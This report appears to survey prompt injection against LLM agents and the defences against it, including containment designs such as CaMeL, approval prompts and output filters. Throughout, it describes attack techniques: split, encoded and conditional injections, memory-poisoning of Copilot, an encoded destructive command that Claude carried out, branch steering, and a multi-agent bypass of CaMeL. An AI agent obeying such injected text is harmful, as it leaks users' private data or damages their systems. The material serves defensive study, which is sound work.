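Persistent attackers have beaten prompts, filters, detectors and trained models in laboratory tests and contests. Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are crude, and a simple measure can stop many of them, so a developer would be partly right to doubt that such a persistent attacker will ever write to the company's mail assistant. But adapting an attack takes fewer resources than the laboratory set-ups suggest, and in some deployments even one successful attack would be unacceptable.

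### The case for a weaker attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that few criminals have. Their search used Gemini 2.5 Pro on its highest reasoning setting to rewrite attacks, with access to the target's response to each one. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a model without safety training. They also tested whether a defence can be broken at all, whereas a company deciding whether to spend an afternoon adding salted tags wants to know how hard the defence is to break.

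Other laboratory attacks are even further from everyday conditions. Nasr and colleagues calculate that a standard gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a 20-token string, and nobody could send one employee that many emails unnoticed.

Cheap defences can also be worthwhile because they raise the attacker's costs. If each try costs *c* and works with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c* / *p*, so a measure that cuts *p* to a tenth makes each success ten times as expensive. In Deep and colleagues' study, the automated attacker needed 90 attacks to empty an undefended chatbot and 2,770 when the prompt began and ended with security rules. If each attack cost one cent, the total would rise from 90 cents to $27.70. Someone who attacks thousands of companies at random may well move on to an easier one. Companies keep their spam filters for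 the same reason, although spammers have adapted to them for decades.

### What OWASP's incident count can show

OWASP's 2026 list offers some support for this view. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The final ranking weights the practitioners' vote at about 75 per cent and the incidents at about 25 per cent. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

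Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten if risks had been ranked by incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

OWASP argues that security teams work so hard to stop injection that few successful attacks appear in public records, which makes the danger look smaller than it is, and calls this a "defense effect". Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

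That is possible, but the count could also be low for other reasons. Attackers may rarely try. Victims may not notice, because a hijacked mail assistant can still return a normal summary, and those who do notice may not publish what happened. Someone recording a leak may also classify it by the data exposed instead of the injection that caused it. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attempts failed and what stopped them, which a count of incidents doesn't include.

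Even if the defence effect is real, the incident count doesn't show which defences produced it. A company that removed its agent's send-mail tool and one that bought a detector would both report no incidents. The count is therefore a reason to doubt that successful injections are common, but not to trust prompts and filters in particular.

### Injections on the open web

Web surveys come closer to measuring attempts. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,722 pages, most of them in the Common Crawl archive, and many had no criminal purpose. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In Common Crawl, site operators had planted about 81 per cent of the injections.

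These attacks seldom worked. When the researchers tested a sample of them on 13 models, no model complied more than 8 per cent of the time.

Google searched the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious injections were mostly simple, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many injections it contained, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

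Security companies have found more deliberate attacks. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for military glasses whose page hid instructions for any AI system reviewing adverts. The page contained 24 separate attempts to deliver the same message. Some used invisible text, some used look-alike letters or split the instruction into pieces, and one decoded the text only after a delay, so that an early scan would miss it.

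This attacker had clearly thought about filters. Putting 24 versions on one page is also a way to retry without feedback, although if one version of a message fails, the others probably will too. The wording was less refined than the delivery. Unit 42 mainly saw claims of authority and requests presented as tests or compliance work across the attacks it observed. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad-review system.

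Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten more examples, which the security company Forcepoint found. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that researchers at Zscaler, another security company, documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages.

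More recent reports suggest that the range of attackers is widening. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents, which could let people with little skill use better attacks. Established businesses can also be a source of injections. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company used these prompts to combat abuse of its services and says it will stop.

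The surveys probably make attacks look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent of their injections tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched for phrases typical of such overrides. Google also began by searching for well-known phrases. Neither search would find a false company procedure written in ordinary business language, the type of attack that worked well in Nasr and colleagues' study. Web archives don't contain private email, so they provide little evidence of what reaches a mail assistant. The security companies look more widely, but they sell protection, so they have a reason to publicise alarming cases.

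### What an ordinary attacker can manage

Nasr and colleagues' search had a large budget, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro it typically needed only 14 queries to get past spotlighting or the sandwich defence. An attacker could make that many by hand in an afternoon, so the size of the budget doesn't explain why those two defences failed.

Attackers don't need detector scores either. Geng and colleagues' attack usually beat PromptGuard without them, using a model small enough for a laptop.

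People can do better than automated searches. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the entrants in Nasr and colleagues' contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers describe the entrants' information and feedback as limited, but entrants knew the user's task and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant has none of this information. The result also pools the attempts of more than 500 people, so it doesn't show what one person could do alone.

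Several teams beat the combined defences in Microsoft's mail-assistant contest without seeing the assistant's replies, though they got feedback on each submission. Real attackers can often practise on their own account first, so they may need to send the victim only one email.

Adapting is also getting easier. Google expects injection attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to automate their attacks. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. These are forecasts and opinions, but coding assistants have already broken published defences by reading the defences' code. A subscription to a coding assistant may now be enough for an attacker who would have needed a research team in 2024.

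The remaining dispute is about how much one successful attack matters. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the few that still work and needs only one to steal private data. That is a good argument about targeted attacks on something valuable, but it is weaker for attacks that each do little harm. If a thousand websites try to slip an advert into a summary, a filter that stops 990 of them does nearly all its owner wants.

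### What existing benchmarks leave out

The argument so far assumes that a static test fairly samples familiar attacks. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, show that the usual benchmarks are too narrow to represent even those attacks. The researchers, several from the Microsoft Security Response Center, classify an injection together with the user's request and the system it enters. For example, the same sentence in an email can be an attack if the employee asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the employee asked the assistant to do what the email says.

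They use nine properties, each with two possible values.

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Source | The system treats it as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts each contain a part |
| Visibility | The user can see the injected text, or can't |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly, or has to decode or translate it |
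| Conditionality | It applies in every case, or only when some condition holds |
| Agent's stored state | It leaves no lasting change, or alters memory or settings |
| Topic | It concerns something else, or the subject of the user's request |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| User's task | It disrupts the task, or lets the agent complete it |

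Each property affects which defences can work. For example, a detector that checks one email at a time may miss an attack split across two emails. A control on untrusted sources may fail once an injection has written a rule into the agent's memory, because the agent may later treat that rule as trusted.

Chang and colleagues applied the scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and the mail contest's dataset. Most concentrate on attacks that are visible, readable, unconditional and contained in a single text, and that leave no lasting change in the agent. The mail contest's dataset is huge but covers only four scenarios.

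The researchers also checked whether the benchmarks test properties in combination. Nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 144. Together, the nine benchmarks miss 19 of these, or about 13 per cent. Fifteen of the 19 are among the 36 combinations that pair two less common values, such as a conditional attack from a trusted source.

Published attacks on real products often have these rarer properties. Chang and colleagues describe six, and only one fits the usual benchmark profile in all five respects. In that attack, a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub led an agent to copy information from private projects into a public one. Among the others:

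- A document about Albert Einstein made Microsoft 365 Copilot finish its summary and ask whether the summary had helped. If the user replied, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations.
- Two web pages each gave the coding agent Devin half of an attack. One led it to start a local web server that exposed its files, and the other led it to open that server to the internet.
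- A PDF of setup instructions contained a destructive command for Claude. Claude refused the plain version but carried out an encoded one.

The researchers chose these cases for their variety, so they don't show how common each property is. They are also demonstrations of vulnerabilities, not records of criminal breaches. But the PDF attack is a small example of adaptation outside a benchmark, since an encoded command worked after the plain one had failed.

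Chang and colleagues tested whether the gaps matter by having a model rewrite 40 office cases from AgentDojo. Each new attack was conditional, concerned the same subject as the user's request, and changed only the content of an action or answer. Against the mail assistant, such an attack might change a meeting's time in the summary, but only if the employee asks about that meeting.

All 40 original attacks failed in every configuration, even with no added defence. The rewritten ones did better.

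| Configuration | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no added defence | 7 of 40 |
| With MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 8 of 40 |
| With a DeBERTa classifier | 3 of 40 |
| With PromptArmor, a model that removes injections | 3 of 40 |
| With CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 1 of 40 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 7 of 40 |

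The numbers are too small to rank the defences, and the rewriting could alter the user's request as well as the attack. Agents completed 90 per cent of users' tasks with PromptArmor, but 40 per cent with the classifier and 27.5 per cent with CaMeL.

The rewritten attacks did not adapt to any defence. The researchers accepted each one because it had the right properties, without checking whether it worked. A vendor could have reported a perfect score on the original 40 cases but would have scored lower on a different fixed list of the same length. So a company that has good reason to expect only unsophisticated attackers should still ask which kinds of attack a static test included.

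Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of injections may be the same attack repeated.

### Which deployments can rely on a static test

A company can decide how much evidence it needs by asking who can add text to the model's input, what the model can then do, and how often an attacker can retry. The judgements in the last column below are rough.

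| Deployment | Who can plant text | Likely harm | Retries | Is a static test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser for staff documents, no tools | Staff | A misleading summary | Few | Usually |
| Summariser for public web pages, no tools or private data | Anyone | A misleading summary | Many, with little feedback | Yes, if no important decision depends on the summary |
| Public chatbot with no secrets or tools | Any user | An embarrassing reply | Many, with full feedback | Only if the company can tolerate such replies |
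| CV screener or ad reviewer | Applicants or advertisers | A wrong decision | Some, plus private practice | No |
| Mail assistant that can send mail | Anyone with the address | Theft of private mail | Many, at little cost | No |
| Coding agent that reads public issues and has access to private code | Anyone with an account | Theft or damage | Many | No |

Mayur Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk, and that the impact grows with the AI's privileges.

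Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker way to spot the most dangerous deployments. Its three properties are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The mail assistant has all three. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have no more than two of them in a session without human approval. Poireault reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel considers both ideas helpful but warns that attacks can work with only two of the properties present. A CV screener may be unable to contact anyone outside the company, but a hidden instruction can still get an applicant an interview.

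The number of retries matters because static tests are too small to measure very low success rates. AgentDojo's office tasks provide 560 combinations of a user's request and an attack. If a defence stopped all of them, a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below about 0.5 per cent (3 ÷ 560, a standard approximation). But at a rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 1,000 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 tries below 1 per cent, the rate per try would have to be below about one in 100,000. A fixed list of a few hundred attacks cannot show that the rate is that low, even if attackers don't adapt.

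For the deployments in the last three rows, a company could run an adaptive test with a realistic budget rather than an unlimited one. It might allow an automated attacker 1,000 tries without access to detector scores, and record how many it needs for each success. This would answer the objection about laboratory attackers and show how long a defence lasts. The company would need to repeat the test as attacks improve. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company can't solve injection once and then leave it behind.

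A deployment can also change category without anyone reconsidering the evidence. If a team gives its document summariser access to incoming mail and a tool for sending replies, it has built the mail assistant, and the static test is no longer adequate.

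## What does the evidence support instead of filtering and prompting?

The evidence best supports containment, in which ordinary code limits what a model can reach or do. Even if a malicious email changes what the model tries to do, these limits may prevent harm. In tests where attackers adapted to the defences, the strictest designs stopped nearly all attacks. However, they also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, and they can't guarantee that a model's summary is true.

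### Draft but don't send

A simple way to contain the mail assistant is to let it draft messages but not send them once it has read mail from a stranger. If an employee asks it to answer a customer's complaint, for example, it could draft the reply, but the employee would have to send it.

1. The application fetches the complaint and records that an outsider wrote it.
2. Before the model reads the complaint, the application's code switches off the send-mail tool and leaves one that saves drafts.
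3. The model writes a reply. If the complaint contains an injection, the draft may include private text or an extra recipient.
4. The employee reads the draft, then sends it, corrects it or deletes it.

Least privilege is simpler, since an assistant that only summarises mail never gets a send-mail tool. David C recommends dropping privileges after the assistant reads untrusted text, which preserves more of its usefulness. The assistant can still send a message that the employee dictates, as long as it hasn't read a stranger's mail first. But the application has to keep the tool off for as long as the untrusted text stays in the model's context or memory, because restoring the tool for the employee's next request would give an attacker another chance.

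Someone also has to decide which tools each job needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent that runs in an isolated compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Each tool has its own channel, and the kernel prevents the agent from using any tool whose channel it hasn't been given. To test this on AgentDojo, the workplace benchmark, the researchers gave the agent channels to the tools used in the benchmark's own solutions. Developers in a real office have no such solutions to consult, so they will probably allow too many tools for some jobs and too few for others.

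### Six ways to design an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six design patterns that limit what an agent can do.

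| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer about their own item |
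| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools does the reading | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

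Map-reduce would suit an employee who asks the mail assistant to forward this month's invoices to the accounts department:

1. The application gives each message to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can't see the other messages.
2. Each copy reports whether its message contains an invoice. The application's code accepts only "yes" or "no" and discards anything else.
3. The code forwards the messages marked "yes" to the accounts department's address.

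A hostile message can make the copy that reads it answer "yes", so the accounts department may receive something that isn't an invoice. The attacker could have done the same by attaching a fake invoice. The message can't add a recipient or affect the decision about any other message, because none of its wording gets past step 2.

This works because the job needs only a yes or no about each message, whereas a summary needs free text. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) extends the idea to other restricted data types. It reports that attacks fell to zero on a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, but only the first two remained as useful as before. Red Hat adds that developers have to build this kind of separation into each application, and that agents may do worse when the conversion removes context.

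Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their patterns with reasoning and ten worked cases. Among designs tested under attack, CaMeL is the best studied. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL combines a planning model, a separate reading model and a record of where each piece of data came from (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send maria@example.com a summary of today's messages about the office move.

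1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
messages = search_mail("office move", date=today)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
send_mail(to="maria@example.com", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them under the name `messages`, without showing them to the planning model.
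3. The reading model, which has no tools, summarises the messages. The interpreter stores the result as `summary`, and the planning model doesn't see that either.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with every value of where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits its record from the messages.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and these records and then allows or denies it.

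If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward private mail, the reading model may well follow it and write something strange in the summary. But the program has only one step that sends mail, which goes to Maria, and the reading model can't add another. Researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*, because the attacker can't change the set of actions the plan allows.

The records in step 4 protect against a different attack. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent searches a chat channel for Bob's email address and sends him a message. The plan is correct, but anyone who can post in the channel can supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can block its use as a recipient.

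The records can also stop confidential data from reaching the wrong person. If a value *v* depends on documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, only people who may read all of them may read *v*:

readers(*v*) = readers(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*d*ₙ)

The policy then lets the agent send *v* only if every recipient belongs to that set. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads a message from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco the second, so only Alex may read a text based on both. The agent therefore can't send that text to Marco on its own, even if the cause is a model mistake and not an attack.

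### Results and cost on AgentDojo

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel tasks. The attacker used Gemini 3.1 Pro to revise each injection over six rounds. It was told how often each version succeeded, but not which defence it faced.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence → CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence → CaMeL |
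|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% → 26% | 52.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% → 53% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 28% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% → 39% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% → 40% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

This attacker had a much smaller budget than the search Nasr and colleagues used to break markers and detectors. But a larger budget should help less against CaMeL, because better wording can't influence a planning model that never reads it. The few successful attacks were all in the travel tasks, possibly because a hostile hotel review can change a recommendation without changing any tool call.

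*The Framing Gap* (2026) compares CaMeL with SecAlign, the training method, on Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording the attack defeated SecAlign, but all 210 attacks failed against a CaMeL-style design. The agent built on that design also summarised nine out of ten harmless pages well. The paper describes this as a favourable case for CaMeL, since the agent's plan didn't depend on what the pages contained.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points. One reason is that the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. If the code is written for a list of messages and the tool returns a single block of text, the program fails. Other tasks, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, can't have a fixed plan. Ma and colleagues call these tasks "action-open", and detectors also fail most often on them. On GPT-4o-mini, the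 adaptive attack succeeded in about half of the action-open cases against each of three filters.

Defences could reduce an agent's usefulness more than AgentDojo results suggest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the usual benchmarks have too few tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads. A defence can therefore score well on them by ignoring outside text that a real job would require. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed, and some of those that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise found CaMeL much slower than prompts and filters, because CaMeL has to generate long programs.

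CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add a description of what each tool returns, which developers can do once for each tool.

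Looser forms of containment can reduce task completion less. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and updates it during the task. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, it lowered task completion by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 7.7 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended jobs, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7 per cent of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7 per cent without it.

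ROPE, which checks whether sensitive details such as a recipient came from the user, did better on those jobs. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3 per cent of them, and 2.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

### False content and other gaps

Control-flow integrity protects the list of possible actions, but not the information that passes through them. If a stranger falsely writes in an email that a meeting has moved, CaMeL will deliver a summary with the wrong time. The design has nothing to block, because the email doesn't need to contain an instruction.

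False information can also affect actions when the plan has branches. An employee might ask the mail assistant to accept a supplier's offer if the supplier has confirmed the price, and to ask for confirmation otherwise. An attacker who fakes the confirmation makes the assistant accept the offer. The attacker has only chosen between two actions that the employee authorised.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents need plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a routine step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's site.

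A policy can distinguish messages to strangers from other messages, but it can't easily distinguish between clicks, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but they also designed attacks that get round each one. Their agent retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

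CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, each of three agents ran its own copy of CaMeL, and the user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack:

1. A database agent retrieved the applicants' details, which included a planted instruction to email them to an outside address.
2. A coordinating agent had the details summarised without showing them to its planning model. Its program then inserted the summary into a request to a third agent, which handled messages.
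3. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. Its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. On an adapted version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against a persistent attacker. The demonstration in step 3 matters more because it shows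 a way to bypass the guarantee.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent, adapted for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Across five models, the results were statistically hard to distinguish from having no defence in nine of ten comparisons. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A single shell command can read, change or send almost anything, so rules about individual commands may be too coarse to separate useful work from an attack.

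### Who writes the policies?

Developers can already try this kind of containment in commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework now includes FIDES, a system that tracks the origin and confidentiality of data. Its example is an agent that sorts public reports of software faults:

1. The agent reads a report, which the developer has labelled untrusted. The report contains a hidden request to publish a file of passwords.
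2. The model obeys and opens the file. FIDES allows this, but now treats everything in the session as private.
3. The model tries to post the passwords as a public comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

The protection depends on the labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Once an untrusted report enters the session, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes the report, so it may block harmless work.

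Microsoft calls FIDES experimental. It has worked with GitHub on an experimental version for the Copilot command-line tool, but that version does not yet cover every tool. To connect a new set of tools through Microsoft's gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through it, and write or choose a policy. For the mail assistant, someone would need to decide whether a colleague's forwarded message counts as trusted when a stranger wrote most of it.

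Some rules also cover more than one step. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily express a rule that every open incident must eventually be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the planning model's program into a map of its possible steps and check such rules before anything runs. For example, their rule for direct messages is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

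where AG means "at every point on every possible path". If a plan could break the rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. This finds problems earlier, but the rule is still only as good as the person or model that wrote it.

### Asking a person to approve

Many products ask the user to approve actions instead of using detailed policies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that they rely heavily on user approval, while researchers have concentrated on permissions that code enforces. For the mail assistant, a confirmation request before every message would stop many attacks if the employee read each request carefully.

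People often stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more direct test described by Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The share they blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

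An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, which is a strong case for replacing routine prompts with one. But it is another detector, and its score on a set of dangerous commands doesn't show how it would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

Approval also fails outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. The same habits would help a hidden injection succeed, though these incidents were not necessarily attacks. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

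Letting users write standing rules may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who approved or rejected each action. The agents carried out 148 unwanted actions under those rules, and users had personally approved 133 of them. Many participants had told the system to ask them first, then approved the actions when it did.

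Fewer and better approval prompts are more promising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that prompts fell by 84 per cent when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what commands can affect. People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans. An employee could therefore approve the mail assistant's plan once, before the assistant reads any mail, as long as code then prevents the plan from changing.

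When the assistant needs approval to send a message, the approval request should show the full text, every recipient and where each address came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attack could still hide stolen data in characters the employee can't see. They also advise against skipping approval for messages to the employee's coworkers, since an attacker might want the assistant to ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. Messages are even harder to check through a voice assistant.

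### The output filter with no recorded leaks

Deep and colleagues report that their output filter let through no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. They tested it in six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with other defences added. That would make 30,000 attacks, so the published total may refer to each configuration.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program look for almost the same thing. Let *S* be the set of strings taken from the system prompt:

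- The filter blocks a reply if it contains any string in *S*.
- The scoring program records a leak if a delivered reply contains any string in *S*.

If the two sets are identical, no leaks can be recorded, whatever the attacker writes or the model does. The sets may differ slightly in the experiment, but everything the scoring program counted came from the system prompt.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that an encoded or paraphrased leak would therefore have gone unrecorded. For example, the chatbot could have given away a password in Base64 or one letter at a time. The attacker was also unlikely to develop attacks that drew out encoded passwords, because it built on its highest-scoring attacks and an encoded password scored zero.

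The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of the secrets and that an attacker's messages can't stop it from doing so, but it doesn't rule out leaks in other forms. The researchers could check for these by decoding the delivered replies and rewarding the attacker for encoded leaks.

Deep and colleagues suggest adding a model to detect paraphrased secrets, which would catch some of these leaks but could also make mistakes. Their other recommendation, to keep credentials out of the prompt and have separate code carry out any operation that needs them, is safer because a model can't reveal a password it has never received.

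The experiment also tested only secrets, not harmful actions. If an injection makes the mail assistant forward a contract, a filter on its replies checks only the summary that the employee receives, and the contract isn't on a list of known secrets either. A check on the recipient is much stronger, because an attacker can disguise a password and decode it later but must use the exact address for the message to arrive.

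### Where containment appears in the guides

The NCSC's article and OWASP's 2026 edition base their advice on containment. OWASP's 2025 list puts it partway down, Red Hat discusses it last of its three approaches, and the AWS page leaves it out. David C refers readers to the papers on CaMeL and the design patterns, which explain how to build containment.

MLflow's *How to Build a Strong Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* identifies the main problem as an agent that can carry out a destructive action as soon as a prompt injection succeeds. Its opening summary accordingly lists least-privilege tools first, ahead of delimiters and filters, and human approval last. But the list of controls to apply immediately, which directly follows the summary, begins with delimiters around untrusted text.

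## How does weak or outdated advice reach the organisations that deploy models?

Much of the weak advice on prompt injection was reasonable when first published. Other organisations then linked to it, shortened it or turned it into a requirement, and there is little sign that they retested it. Some pages containing this advice stayed online unchanged long after researchers had broken the defences it recommends.

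### From a teaching site to a software marketplace

The sandwich defence is the clearest case, because Sander Schulhoff taught it and later helped to break it. He founded Learn Prompting, whose guide has taught three million people to prompt ChatGPT, according to his biography on the site. In *Sandwich Defense*, he explains the method in about a minute and says he expects it to be more secure than putting the instruction only at the end. He gives no measurements, but warns of a "defined dictionary attack", in which the attacker tells the model in advance how to answer the reminder.

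The advice reached Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and outlasted the evidence against it:

1. Schulhoff last updated his page on 23 October 2024. The Indonesian version of Schulhoff's page dates from that August.
2. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, an undated page for outside developers, recommends the method and links to Schulhoff's page for an example.
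3. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that their automated search defeated the defence in almost every scenario on most models. Schulhoff was a main contributor to that study and helped to organise its contest. The study even cites his page as the source of the method.
4. Salesforce still recommended sandwiching in August 2026, and Schulhoff's page was unchanged on 27 November 2026.

The Salesforce page has no date, so developers can't tell whether it predates the study. The page also leaves out Schulhoff's warning about the dictionary attack, which readers see only if they follow the link.

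The rest of Salesforce's page is more careful. It advises against fixed markers and tells developers to generate a new random marker for every call to the model, as the spotlighting paper also recommends. The page therefore mixes good and outdated advice without indicating which is which.

The defence may still be useful outside the setting that Nasr and colleagues studied. They repeated a user's request to an agent, whereas Schulhoff's example repeats a developer's instruction to translate some text. In Deep and colleagues' chatbot study, repeating the security rules delayed the attacker considerably. But a developer who reads either page won't learn that the defence mostly fails for agents, which many of Salesforce's developers now build.

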